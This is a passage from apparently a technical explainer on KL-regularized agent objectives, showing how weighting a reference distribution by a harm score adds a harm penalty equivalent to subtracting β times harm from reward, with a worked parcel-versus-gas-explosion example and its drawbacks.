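A third possibility is to make the reference probability itself depend on harm, as the section on smoothing suggested for the parcel and the gas explosion. Let h(x) be a harm score, and multiply each reference probability by exp(−h(x)) before rescaling so that the total is 1. The new penalty is then

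D(P‖Q′) = D(P‖Q) + (average of h under P) + a constant.

Because the constant is the same for every agent, this prior has exactly the same effect as subtracting β · h(x) from the reward. With a score of 20 for the explosion and 0 for the parcel, the explosion's penalty rises from 16.8 to about 36.8 nats, while the parcel's stays the same.

One drawback is that the extra penalty for harm, in units of reward, is β times the harm score. If the designers lower β from 0.1 to 0.01 to encourage exploration, the extra penalty for an explosion falls from 2 to 0.2. Subtracting harm from the reward directly, with its own weight, avoids this. Either way, somebody has to supply the scores, and an unforeseen disaster that gets a score of zero by default is penalized no more than the parcel.
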